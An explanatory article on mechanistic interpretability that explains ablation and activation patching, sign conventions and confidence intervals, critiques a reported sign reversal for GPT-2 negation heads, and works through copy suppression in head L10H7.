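# When removing the same model components helps on one dataset and hurts on another

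## What an intervention effect is and what its sign means

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained neural network's internal parts to work out how it produces its outputs. Researchers often change one part of a language model, run the model on a set of test sentences, and compare its scores with those of the unchanged model. If the scores get worse, they usually conclude that the part was helping.

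Sometimes the same change to a model raises scores on one set of sentences and lowers them on another. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) reported such a case in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*. They switched off a small group of components in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still study, and measured how it responded to words such as "not" and "never". The average score rose on sentences they had generated from templates and fell slightly on a public benchmark. The components may do different jobs on the two datasets, or the scores may have changed for a less interesting reason. We need to know what the score measures before we can tell which.

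### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, as are most large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers), called the residual stream, for each token position. At the start, this vector encodes only the token and its position. Each layer then computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back to it.

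Attention heads carry information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, uses them to mix the contents of the residual stream at those positions, transforms the mix, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. The other main components, the MLPs (small feed-forward networks), process each position separately. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

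After the last layer, an output matrix converts the residual stream at the final position into one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so the final vector is a sum of contributions, and we can ask what one part contributed. A component is any part of the network that a researcher can change on its own, such as an attention head or an MLP's output at one token position. It can be as large as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, or as small as a single neuron.

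### One ablation on one sentence

The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated many such sentences from 15 templates and named the task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". One of their metrics was the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen wrong token, here Mary minus John. A positive value means the model assigns a higher probability to Mary than to John, and zero means it assigns them equal probability.

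The logit difference also has a direct reading in probabilities. A token's log-probability is its logit $z$ minus a normalising term that is the same for every token, so the term cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

$$\log p(\text{Mary}) - \log p(\text{John}) = z_{\text{Mary}} - z_{\text{John}}$$

With natural logarithms, the difference is measured in nats. A difference of 3 nats makes Mary about 20 times ($e^3$) as probable as John. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's difference averaged 3.56 nats over 100,000 sentences, and that the model favoured the right name 99.3% of the time.

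To ablate a component is to replace its output with zero, with an average, or with its value from another input, so that whatever it computed for this input is lost. With invented scores, one ablation of a head (call it head A) goes like this:

1. Run the model on the sentence. Mary gets 14.0 and John gets 11.0, so the logit difference is +3.0.
2. Run it again, and when the computation reaches head A, overwrite the head's output at the last token with zeros. Later layers compute as usual, but from the altered residual stream.
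3. Read the new scores. Mary gets 12.4 and John gets 11.4, a logit difference of +1.0.
4. Subtract the old value from the new one: 1.0 − 3.0 = −2.0.

The ablation effect is −2.0 nats, so head A was helping. Suppose zeroing another head, B, gives Mary 14.3 and John 10.3. The logit difference is now +4.0 and the effect is +1.0, so head B was working against the right answer.

GPT-2 small has heads of both kinds. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with what the head produced on sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit difference dropped sharply for three heads in the final layers, which they called Name Mover Heads because these heads attend to a name and copy it to the output. It rose sharply for two other heads, which also attend to names but lower the logit of the name they attend to.

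The −2.0 in the example isn't exactly what head A added, because later components receive an altered residual stream and may change their outputs in response. Researchers call this response self-repair when it undoes part of the damage. Self-repair can be large. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. An effect near zero is therefore weak evidence that a component was doing nothing.

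Zeroing one head is also easy to get wrong. GPT-2 places the outputs of a layer's twelve heads side by side, then multiplies them by one matrix, which mixes them. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice after this mixing, and so removed a mixture of all twelve heads' outputs. On a word-copying task, the code's effects for the 144 heads were almost uncorrelated with those from a correct ablation (r = 0.057), and the two versions shared none of their top five heads. If two studies disagree about the sign of a head's effect, a good first check is whether both actually ablated that head.

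### One activation patch

Activation patching copies a component's output from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the first prompt the source and the second the destination. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining these methods to non-experts, describes a patching experiment as three runs, one on each prompt without patching and a third with the copied output in place.

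For the Mary and John sentence, a suitable source prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is John. The two prompts differ in one word, so most of what the model computes about them (that the text is English, that a name should come next) is the same in both runs, and the patch doesn't change it. In the source run, again with invented scores, Mary gets 11.0 and John gets 14.0. The researcher saves head A's output at the last token, then overwrites head A's output with it in the destination run, where the logit difference was +3.0 without the patch. Mary now gets 11.9 and John 12.4. The logit difference, still Mary minus John, is −0.5, so the effect is −0.5 − 3.0 = −3.5.

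The copying can go in either direction. If the original sentence is the "clean" prompt and the altered one is the "corrupted" prompt, the patch just described copies from corrupted to clean. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and it tests whether the patch breaks the behaviour. Denoising copies from clean to corrupted and tests whether the patch restores it.

The sign of an effect depends partly on whether the experiment is noising or denoising. In a denoising run, the destination is the corrupted sentence, which scores −3.0 on Mary minus John. If pasting in head A's clean output raises the score to −1.0, the effect is +2.0. Head A helps in both experiments, but its effect is negative under noising, which removes its useful output, and positive under denoising, which supplies it.

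Ablation and patching both fit the basic intervention defined by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) in *Causal Abstraction*, which replaces the rule that normally computes a variable with a constant. The experiments differ in the constant, here called the replacement value. It may be zero, random noise, the component's output on one other prompt, or its mean output over a reference set of prompts. Wang and colleagues took their means from sentences with three unrelated names, template by template, so that the average kept the grammar but not the identity of the names. Both the replacement value and the metric can affect the sign of an effect as well as its size. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, varied the metric and the way of corrupting the prompt, and found that either choice could lead to different conclusions about which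 components matter.

### From one sentence to a dataset

Nobody draws conclusions about a head from one sentence. Researchers average over an evaluation set, the collection of prompts on which they measure the effect. For an evaluation set $D$ and a metric $m$, the average effect is

$$E_D = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\left[m_{\text{after}}(x) - m_{\text{before}}(x)\right]$$

where $m_{\text{before}}(x)$ is the metric on prompt $x$ in the untouched model and $m_{\text{after}}(x)$ is the metric on the same prompt with the intervention in place. If an evaluation set has three prompts with effects of −2.0, −0.5 and +1.0, then $E_D$ is −0.5. The component helps on average, and there is still one prompt on which it does harm.

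An intervention effect is always the metric after the intervention minus the metric before it. On a metric where higher is better, a negative effect from an ablation or a noising patch means that the component was helping, and a positive effect means that it was hindering. The signs mean the opposite for denoising patches, as noted above.

Published papers don't all follow this convention, so two papers could report effects of opposite sign for the same head and still agree about what it does. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, a study of heads that support or oppose correct answers, uses the formula's definition for the effect of removing a group of heads. Huang subtracts the other way, before minus after, so that important heads have positive effects. The five heads that Huang selected on the copying task have a mean effect of 0.412 nats in that paper, which is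 −0.412 under the after-minus-before convention. Al Mofael and colleagues subtract in the usual order but treat lower scores as better, so a positive effect in their paper means that ablation did damage.

### What counts as a sign reversal

A sign reversal occurs when the same intervention on the same components, measured with the same metric, has a positive effect on one evaluation set and a negative effect on another, and each effect is distinguishable from zero. The model's weights, the token position and the rule for choosing the replacement value are the same in both cases. The metric's formula is also the same, though the correct and wrong tokens will usually differ between datasets.

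A sign reversal requires both effects to be distinguishable from zero. An average over a few hundred prompts is an estimate, and a different few hundred would have given a somewhat different number. Researchers commonly measure this uncertainty with a bootstrap. They draw prompts at random from the evaluation set, with replacement, until they have a new set of the original size, recompute the average, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results forms a confidence interval. If ablating a head gives −0.40 on one dataset, with an interval from −0.55 to −0.25, and +0.20 on another, with an interval from +0.10 to +0.30, the effect reverses sign. If the second result were +0.03, with an interval from −0.05 to +0.11, the head would have a clear effect on the first dataset and no established direction on the second.

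Prompts built from the same template resemble one another, so they carry less independent information than the same number of unrelated prompts. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026), a study of how models learn the Mary and John task during training, accounts for this by resampling the templates first and then the prompts within each template.

The prompts used to choose the components, called the discovery set, need separate treatment because effects measured on them tend to look larger than they are. Choosing the heads with the largest measured effects favors heads whose measurements were inflated by chance. Huang split 200 copying prompts in half, chose the top five heads on one half and measured them on the other. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on both halves (a rank correlation of 0.974), so chance had little effect on it. But both halves came from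 the same generator, so their agreement shows only that the ranking is stable for that kind of prompt.

Effects can also change sign when the data stay the same. One ablation may lower one metric and raise another. Replacing a head's output with zero may make the head look helpful, while replacing it with a mean may make it look harmful. The sign can also change during training. Dahiya and Blondin studied Pythia 160M, a small open model with checkpoints saved throughout training, and overwrote the residual stream at the second mention of the repeated name. Early in training, when the model wrongly favoured that name, the patch raised the logit difference by 0.953. At the end of training, the same patch on the same task lowered it by 4.123. None of these is a sign reversal in the sense defined above, but each can help explain one. For instance, the model's performance before the intervention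 may differ between two datasets, much as it does between two checkpoints.

### Why the direction matters

Interpretability researchers use these effects to argue that they have found a circuit, a set of components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the Mary and John task has 26 heads. When they replaced the output of every other head with an average, the logit difference stayed at 87% of its normal value, which is evidence that the 26 heads are nearly enough for the task. Researchers test whether a behaviour needs a component by removing that component. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), a history of the method, describes the basic recipe as removing a head, measuring the change in performance, and inferring whether the task needs the head.

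That inference depends on the direction of the change. If ablating a head worsens performance by 2.0 nats on one dataset and 0.3 nats on another, a researcher can still claim that the head supports the behaviour on both, but less on the second. If ablation instead improves performance by 0.3 nats on the second dataset, the claim is false there.

How much else a sign reversal undermines depends on how much the researcher had claimed. Huang ranks causal claims from weakest to strongest: correlation, the ability to decode information from a component, an intervention effect, a causal contribution specific to the task, and a mechanistic role. A reversal doesn't undermine the third claim, because the effect on the first dataset is still real. The two stronger claims are harder to establish even without a reversal. Huang's five heads had a solid effect on copying, but the evidence that they mattered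 more for copying than for an unrelated arithmetic task was weak, and it got weaker in a larger run (p = 0.078, then 0.274).

Most circuit papers end with a role claim, a statement of what a component does, such as "this head detects negation". These claims don't name a dataset, although the measurements behind them always come from one. Heimersheim and Nanda caution that patching results hold only for the prompts in the experiment. Circuit explanations also use measured effects to predict what will happen under new conditions. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show that patching one component at a time generally cannot establish whether a head that contributes +0.5 to a logit difference would still contribute +0.5 after a change in an earlier head. When they tested this directly on one connection in the Mary and John circuit,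 the later head's effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. That is reassuring for that connection, but all the test prompts came from the same task, and a change of dataset alters the inputs to every component at once.

A component can do the same thing on two datasets but help on one and hurt on the other, so a reversal in the effect's sign does not by itself refute a claim about the component's role. For example, a head that copies a name to the output raises the logit difference when that name is the right answer and lowers it when that name is the wrong one.

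## A reported reversal examined: the negation heads of GPT-2

Al Mofael and colleagues wanted to know which parts of GPT-2 small handle negation. From eight templates they generated 12,000 pairs of sentences about capital cities, abilities, jobs, colours and other everyday facts. Each pair consists of an affirmative sentence and its negation. They measured how probable the model made the same target word $t$ after the affirmative beginning and after the negated one, and called the difference the Negation Effect Score, or NES:

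$$\text{NES} = \log P(t \mid \text{affirmative}) - \log P(t \mid \text{negated})$$

If the model gives the target "swim" a probability of 0.20 after "A fish can" and 0.10 after "A fish cannot" (invented numbers), the NES is log 0.20 − log 0.10, or 0.69 nats. Al Mofael and colleagues count any positive score as a failure because they take it to mean that the model's bias towards the fact has overridden the word "not".

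To find the relevant heads, they copied head outputs from the affirmative run into the negated run, at the last token before the target, and ranked the heads by how much NES changed. The effects were largest around layers 4 and 5, especially for heads L5H11 (layer 5, head 11, counting from zero) and L4H4. They then zeroed the outputs of more and more of the top-ranked heads, and the average NES rose. Ablating randomly chosen heads gave flat or noisy curves. Finally, they filled the ablated heads with outputs saved from the affirmative run, which they called a rescue, and NES rose further.

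The result held for different wordings. For the template about abilities, they used 938 pairs for development and held out 402 for testing. On the held-out pairs, ablation raised NES for all five forms of negation they tried ("can't", "cannot", "does not", "doesn't" and "never").

Al Mofael and colleagues also tested the heads on xNot360, a public benchmark of 360 sentence pairs. Ablating the top eight heads lowered the average NES from 0.762 to 0.755, and the rescue brought it to 0.764. They concluded that the same circuit operates on both datasets but has opposite effects.

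### What a change in NES measures

NES compares two runs of the model, but the ablation touches only one of them. The affirmative run is the same before and after, so its term cancels when we subtract the old score from the new one:

$$\text{NES}_{\text{after}} - \text{NES}_{\text{before}} = \log P_{\text{before}}(t \mid \text{negated}) - \log P_{\text{after}}(t \mid \text{negated})$$

A rise in NES therefore means only that the ablation made the target less probable after the negated beginning. If zeroing the heads halves the probability of "swim" after "A fish cannot", from 0.10 to 0.05, NES rises from 0.69 to 1.39. Al Mofael and colleagues would call this weaker sensitivity to negation, even though the model is now half as likely to produce the false sentence "A fish cannot swim".

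The target can also become less probable for reasons unrelated to negation. If the heads help the model predict that some verb comes next, zeroing them might halve the probabilities of "swim", "fly" and "run" alike. NES would again rise by 0.69, but the logit differences between these verbs would stay the same. The random-head control shows that removing heads at random doesn't have this effect, but not whether the chosen heads deal with negation or with something else that makes these targets likely.

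### Whether a positive score is a failure

If a model has learned that fish can swim and its predictions take account of the word "cannot", then "swim" should be less probable after "A fish cannot" than after "A fish can", which gives a positive NES. If negation had no effect on the model's predictions, the score would be about zero. So for a pair like this one, the natural reading of the score is the opposite of the label Al Mofael and colleagues gave it.

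*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the natural reading, in which a model is sensitive to negation when adding "not" shifts its preference away from the answer that suits the affirmative sentence. By this standard, six recent open models are sensitive on 95 to 98% of prompt pairs.

A well-known example of this conflict comes from *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019), which Al Mofael and colleagues cite. Kassner and Schütze had BERT-large, an older language model, fill in the blank after "Birds can" and "Birds cannot". Its top prediction was "fly" both times, with a log-probability of −0.5 in the affirmative sentence and −0.3 in the negated one. The NES is −0.2, which would count as a success in the GPT-2 study, but Kassner and Schütze present the result as a failure.

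The label does fit pairs in which the negated sentence is true. For "Penguins can fly" and "Penguins cannot fly", an accurate model should give "fly" a higher probability after "cannot" than after "can", so a positive NES would be an error. But Al Mofael and colleagues describe a failure as factual bias overriding the negation, which only makes sense if the affirmative sentence is true.

Swapping the label reverses the paper's baseline results. On the template about capital cities, NES was positive for every pair, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 100%. The average NES was 2.04 nats, so negation typically made the target nearly eight times less probable. The best template by the same measure, about driving vehicles, had a failure rate of 24.57% and an average NES of −2.26 nats. Negation there typically made the target almost ten times more probable, which looks like the worst result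 of the eight.

A positive NES doesn't prove understanding either. Its size depends partly on what else can follow "not". Kassner and Schütze found that after "The capital of X is not", the most likely continuations were words such as "listed" and "known", which lowers the probability of every city. A target can also lose probability and still be the most likely continuation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight recent models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". When a model had answered the ordinary question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37 to 71% of cases. Zhou and colleagues saw the same gap between sensitivity and accuracy. Their six models chose the correct word from two candidates on only 45 to 58% of negated prompts.

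The GPT-2 study is inconsistent about whether a high NES is good or bad. Al Mofael and colleagues label a high NES as bad, but their explanation fits the results on both datasets only if it is good. They suggest that on the templates, the heads mainly favour factual, affirmative statements, so ablating them removes "affirmative pressure" and can help the model respect the negation, yet ablation raised NES there. On xNot360, they suggest that the heads amplify words like "not", so ablating them does slight harm, yet ablation lowered NES there. In their abstract, they also describe the rise to 0.764 on xNot360 as restored performance.

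Changing whether a high or low NES counts as good flips the interpretation on both datasets, so the reversal remains, but the heads then help on the other dataset. If a high NES is good, the heads hinder negation on the templates and support it very slightly on xNot360.

### What the rescue put back

A rescue experiment normally restores what an ablation removed, to check that the damage disappears. Here, that would mean putting back each head's own output from the negated run, which would return NES exactly to its starting value. Al Mofael and colleagues instead inserted outputs from the affirmative run. Their rescue is therefore an activation patch, and it can't show whether the ablation was reversible.

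The patch also raised NES on the templates. Al Mofael and colleagues read the rise as a sign that the heads carry affirmative evidence, but copying over such evidence should move a positive NES down towards zero. Copying the model's entire final state from the affirmative run, for example, would make the two runs' predictions identical and NES zero. By the algebra above, the rise means that the heads' affirmative outputs made "swim" less probable after "A fish cannot" than setting those outputs to zero did.

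Yoon and colleagues did a comparable experiment on Gemma 3 12B, a much larger model, with the expected result. They selected the heads whose attention changed most when a question was negated, and replaced those heads' outputs with the ones from the question without negation. This shifted the model's preference back towards its original answer more than patching matched random heads did. Their metric compares two whole answers, and they used prompts on which the model had handled negation correctly, so the two studies differ in more than the model. Still, it is hard to see why patching in outputs from the affirmative prompt would make the affirmative answer less likely in GPT-2. One possible reason is that the patch mixes outputs computed for "can" with a residual stream that encodes "cannot", a combination that never arises in normal use.

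The three conditions compare as follows, with a higher NES meaning a less probable target:

| What the heads contribute in the negated run | NES on the templates | NES on xNot360 |
|---|---|---|
| Their own output (baseline) | lowest | 0.762 |
| Zeros (ablation) | higher | 0.755 |
| Output from the affirmative run (rescue) | highest | 0.764 |

Compared with the baseline, the patch raised NES on both datasets. Only zeroing the heads gave opposite signs.

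### A shift of 0.007 nats

The drop on xNot360 is tiny. A change of −0.007 nats means ablation made the target about 0.7% more probable, for example 10.07% instead of 10%.

Whether so small an average over 360 pairs is distinguishable from zero depends on how widely the effect varies from pair to pair. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the change in NES across pairs, a 95% confidence interval extends about $1.96\,s/\sqrt{360}$ on either side of the average. For an average of −0.007, the interval excludes zero only if

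$$s < \frac{0.007 \times \sqrt{360}}{1.96} \approx 0.068$$

Because the published scores are rounded to three decimals, the true shift could be from 0.006 to 0.008, which puts the limit on the standard deviation between 0.058 and 0.077. A change of 0.068 nats in one pair changes the target's probability by about 7%. So the result is distinguishable from zero only if, for most pairs, zeroing eight heads at once changed the target's probability by less than about 7%. That could be true, but it would be surprising for heads that supposedly handle negation. For the rescue's rise of 0.002 nats above baseline to be distinguishable from zero, the standard deviation would have to be below about 0.019.

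Al Mofael and colleagues give no confidence interval or standard deviation for the three xNot360 averages, and they say in their chart's caption that they zoomed in on the vertical axis to make the differences visible. The limit of 0.068 is also generous, because it treats the 360 pairs as independent even though many share a sentence pattern. A confidence interval would be easy to calculate, since their code saved the NES of every pair.

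The effect on the templates is consistent across wordings. Without an interval for xNot360, the GPT-2 result is only a candidate for a sign reversal, even before applying the formal test for opposite effects described in a later section.

### What xNot360 contains

Nguyen, Goebel and colleagues (2023) made the xNot360 benchmark from templates. They explain in *A negation detection assessment of GPTs* that they wrote sentence patterns and then negated some of the parts. The sentences are 5 to 20 words long, and many are conditionals about law, driving or health. Al Mofael and colleagues nevertheless describe xNot360 as natural text, in contrast to their own templates.

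The benchmark was built for a different task, in which a model sees two sentences and must decide whether the second negates the first. It does in 180 of the 360 pairs, and in the rest it does not, although the second sentence often contains a "not" that the first lacks.

The distinction matters for conditionals. "If I study hard, I will pass" has the form $A \to B$. Adding "not" to both halves gives $\neg A \to \neg B$, "If I do not study hard, I will not pass." Both sentences are true of someone who studies hard and passes, so neither is the negation of the other, even though they sound like opposites. The negation of the first sentence is $A \wedge \neg B$, "I study hard and do not pass."

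NES treats every such pair alike. Suppose the last word of each sentence is the target. One of the 180 pairs that are not negations starts with "If a person is granted parole, they can be released from prison early." In the second sentence, the person is *not* granted parole and *cannot* be released early. Both sentences are sensible, so an ideal model would give "early" about the same probability in each, and its NES would be near zero.

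In another of these pairs, the second sentence is "If you do not drive in the designated lane, you will avoid penalties". A reader who noticed the "not" would find this odd, and a good model might well give "penalties" a lower probability. But little else fits after "you will avoid", so a low NES wouldn't be strong evidence of a failure either.

An average over all 360 pairs therefore mixes cases where the target should become less probable with cases where it shouldn't, so neither a rise nor a fall in it has a clear meaning. Limiting the analysis to the 180 true negations would make the average easier to interpret but less precise. The confidence interval around a shift of 0.007 would then exclude zero only if the standard deviation were below about 0.048.

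The benchmark also gives little reason to expect a working negation circuit in GPT-2. When Nguyen and colleagues asked a GPT-2 model whether the second sentence negated the first, it output "yes" for all 360 pairs, scoring exactly 50%. GPT-2 was not trained to answer questions, and it might use negation when predicting words but still fail this test. But Tariq, Cong and colleagues also found, in *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, that GPT-2 small performed close to random on synthetic logic tasks. They concluded that its output depends on which words are present and not on how they combine.

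### The proposed explanation and how to test it

Al Mofael and colleagues' explanation, which they call a hypothesis, is reasonable once the label is reversed. If the heads promote the factual continuation on the templates, removing them should make "swim" less probable after "A fish cannot", and NES should rise, as it did. If they respond to "not" on xNot360 by lowering the target's probability, removing them should raise that probability, and NES should fall.

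Work on larger models makes this more plausible. Zhou and colleagues blocked attention at the last token by letting heads attend only to the first token and the last token itself, so the heads could not bring in information from the rest of the sentence. In Llama 3.1 8B, blocking layers around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, while blocking layers around layer 17 raised it. So one model can contain parts that carry the negation and parts that promote the affirmative answer even when the prompt is negated. These parts were in different layers, however, whereas the GPT-2 hypothesis requires the same heads to do both.

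Heads that perform more than one task seem to be common in GPT-2 small. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) estimates, from the ten most prominent features of each of the 144 heads, that about 90% perform at least two tasks. L5H11 and L4H4 are not among the notable heads it lists. The closest to a negation head is one in layer 2 that deals with short phrases after words such as "not", "just" and "never". The paper describes its method as a rough heuristic, so a head's absence from the list is weak evidence.

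The rescue results count against the hypothesis. On the templates, affirmative outputs should favour the factual continuation, so pasting them in should have lowered NES below its ablated value. On xNot360, an affirmative run usually has no "not" for the heads to amplify, so pasting in its outputs should have lowered NES much as zeroing did. NES rose on both datasets, though the differences on xNot360 may be noise.

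The position of the negation could also explain the reversal. In "A fish cannot", the last token before the target is the negation. In many xNot360 sentences the "not" comes much earlier, so heads acting at the last token can only get information about it from other positions. According to *How Language Models Compute Negation* (2026), Gemma 3 and Qwen3 first merge negation into their representation of the relation in question (such as "capital of"), then pass the result to the final position in the middle and later layers. Yoon and colleagues likewise found that the direct route from the negation word to the last token has little effect in Gemma 3 12B. If GPT-2 works in a similar way, interventions at the last token would affect different stages of this process on the two datasets.

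A better experiment would start from prompts like those of Zhou and colleagues, which come in affirmative and negated pairs, each with two candidate words. After "An animal that is an amphibian is a", the right word might be "frog", and with "not an amphibian" it might be "mammal". The logit difference between the two words shows whether an ablation changes the choice between them, and a general loss of confidence would largely cancel out. The experiment would ablate the heads in both the affirmative and negated runs. Heads that only promote facts should help "frog" in both. Heads that respond to "not" should matter mainly in the negated run, and should stop mattering there if a neutral word such as "also" replaces "not".

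One could find out which difference between the datasets matters by writing the same facts both as short statements and as longer conditionals. If the effect changes sign with the sentence form, the form is responsible. Each average would need a confidence interval and a comparison with random sets of eight heads from the same layers.

Ablating the eight heads one at a time would also help. So far the opposite signs have been found only for the group as a whole, and the group's effect can reverse even if no single head's effect does. Suppose some of the heads always promote the factual word and others always respond to "not". If the first kind has the larger effect on the templates and the second kind has the larger effect on xNot360, the total changes sign even though each head has the same function on both datasets.

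## Heads that do the same thing everywhere but help only on some data

Ablating a single head can also help on some data and hurt on other data, even though the head does the same thing on both. The best-studied example is L10H7, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small.

### Copy suppression

L10H7 is one of the two heads that Wang and colleagues found working against the right name in the Mary and John task. It is odd for a trained model to contain a head like this, since training rewards accurate predictions. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, looked for an explanation in OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of the web pages on which GPT-2 was trained. They used the term negative heads for heads that mainly reduce the model's confidence in particular tokens, and they found that L10H7 does this in a specific way, which they named copy suppression. For the text "All's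 fair in love and", it works like this:

1. Components in earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, here "love".
2. At the last position, L10H7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head adds a vector to the residual stream that lowers the logit of "love". Probabilities sum to one, so "war" and all the other tokens become more likely.

To check the third step, McDougall and colleagues calculated from the model's weights how L10H7 would change every logit if it attended to just one token. For 84.70% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. To check the second step, they similarly calculated which token the head would attend to when the model was predicting a given token. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, it was that same token. The pattern also held on real text, where a token that received more than 10% of L10H7's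 attention was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases.

They then built a stripped-down version of the head that could do nothing but copy suppression. It attended only to the tokens that the model was already predicting most strongly, and the only part of its output they kept was the part that lowered those tokens' logits. They replaced everything else with averages. If the stripped-down head were a perfect substitute, the model's predictions would not change. They measured the change with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ, and compared it with the change from ablating the head's direct contribution to the output:

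$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average divergence with the stripped-down head}}{\text{average divergence with the head ablated}}$$

The result was 76.9%, which is high for a description of one head across general web text, but the share fell to 45% when measured by the absolute change in loss instead of the KL divergence. The two restrictions that define the stripped-down head also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads, so a score of 50% would have been weak evidence for the description.

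Ablating L10H7 raises the model's average loss (the negative log-probability of the actual next token) on web text, so the head helps there on average. But McDougall and colleagues found that it made predictions worse on almost as many tokens as it made them better. Half of its total benefit came from the 5% of tokens where it had the largest effect.

In the Mary and John task, the same three steps hurt performance. The Name Mover Heads predict "Mary", and L10H7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit, even though "Mary" is the right answer in every prompt.

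### When lowering a copied token helps

We can work out when copy suppression helps and when it hurts. Suppose the model, without the head, gives the copied token a probability $p$, and the head lowers that token's logit by a small amount $s$. Lowering one logit by $s$ multiplies the softmax denominator by $1 - p + pe^{-s}$, which is about $1 - sp$ when $s$ is small. The normalising term in every log-probability is the log of this denominator, so it falls by about $sp$, which has two consequences:

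- Every other token's log-probability rises by $sp$.
- The copied token's log-probability changes by $-s + sp$, which is a fall of $s(1-p)$.

If the copied token is the right answer in a fraction $q$ of cases, the average change in the log-probability of the right answer is

$$(1-q)\,sp - q\,s(1-p) = s(p-q)$$

The head helps when $p$ is greater than $q$, that is, when the model gives the copied token too high a probability. If the model gives copied tokens a probability of 50% and they are right 50% of the time, the head makes no difference on average.

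With $s = 0.4$ and $p = 0.5$, the head changes the average log-probability of the right answer by $0.4 \times (0.5 - 0.3) = +0.08$ nats on a dataset where the copied token is right 30% of the time, and by $0.4 \times (0.5 - 1) = -0.20$ nats on a dataset where it is always right. Ablating the head undoes these changes, so the ablation effects are −0.08 and +0.20. The sign reverses even though the head lowers the copied token's logit by the same amount on both datasets.

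The approximation slightly overstates how much the head helps. With the exact denominator, the two changes are +0.06 and −0.22 nats, and the head stops helping once the copied token is right more than 45% of the time. The formula also assumes that $s$ is the same for every prompt. If the head suppresses some tokens more strongly than others, the prompts with the strongest suppression count for more in the average.

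When the copied token is always right or always wrong, the model's confidence doesn't affect the sign of the change. If the token is always right, as in the Mary and John task, the change is $s(p-1)$, which is negative for any $p$ below 1, so copy suppression must hurt. If it is always wrong, the change is $sp$, so copy suppression must help. The logit difference gives the same signs, because it falls by $s$ when the head suppresses the correct token and rises by $s$ when the head suppresses the wrong token used for comparison. The evidence on L10H7 comes from the logit difference on the Mary and John prompts and the loss on web text, so it doesn't meet the definition of a sign reversal, which requires a single metric. But the algebra suggests that the signs would still differ if both experiments used log-probability.

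The formula also fits a measurement of calibration, which is how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. McDougall and colleagues found that most heads make GPT-2 more overconfident on web text, while L10H7 makes it less overconfident. They caution that reducing overconfidence may be a side effect and not the reason the head formed during training.

Other models have heads that lower the wrong name in the Mary and John task. Dahiya and Blondin examined fully trained Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. In each one, they looked for the head that most weakened the preference for the correct name when replaced with an average. All three heads attended to the second mention of the repeated name (John, in the example) and lowered its logit, with direct contributions of −6.22, −2.10 and −7.27. Like L10H7, they lower a name they attend to, which helps here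 because that name is always the wrong answer.

### Context against stored facts

The value of copying also depends on whether the copied text is true. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 small on 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple" from training. It ranked the copied answer above the recalled one 96% of the time.

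Two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, stood out for favouring the stored fact. They are the same two that work against the right name in the Mary and John task. They attended to "Google" and lowered its logit rather than promoting "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues ablated both heads, the share of factual answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. When they multiplied the two heads' attention to the false word by five, which makes the heads suppress it about five times as strongly, the share rose from 4% to 50%.

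So the heads that hurt performance on the Mary and John prompts improve it here if "Apple" counts as correct. But "Google" is arguably the right answer, since the prompt includes the word "Redefine". If "Google" counts as correct, the heads hurt performance on these prompts too, even though the model hasn't changed.

Ortu and colleagues described the heads as supporting the factual answer, but the heads may instead suppress any copied token, true or false. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by putting the true fact in the prompt, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Heads that suppress only falsehoods should not change the answer to this prompt. But as the heads' attention to the stated fact was strengthened, the share of factual answers fell steadily, to below 90% at five times the normal attention and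 below 70% at ten times. On the original prompts with false statements, the same changes had raised the share from about 4% to 50% and 53%, respectively.

This is a much better example of a sign reversal than the negation result. The heads, the intervention and the metric are the same, and the prompts differ only in whether the copied statement is true. The intervention strengthens the heads instead of ablating them, so an increase means that they help. With about 10,000 prompts, the standard error of a percentage is at most half a point if the prompts are independent, so the changes are far too large to be noise. The reversal refutes the claim that these heads favour facts, but we would expect it from copy suppression, because the edit changes $q$ from 0 to 1.

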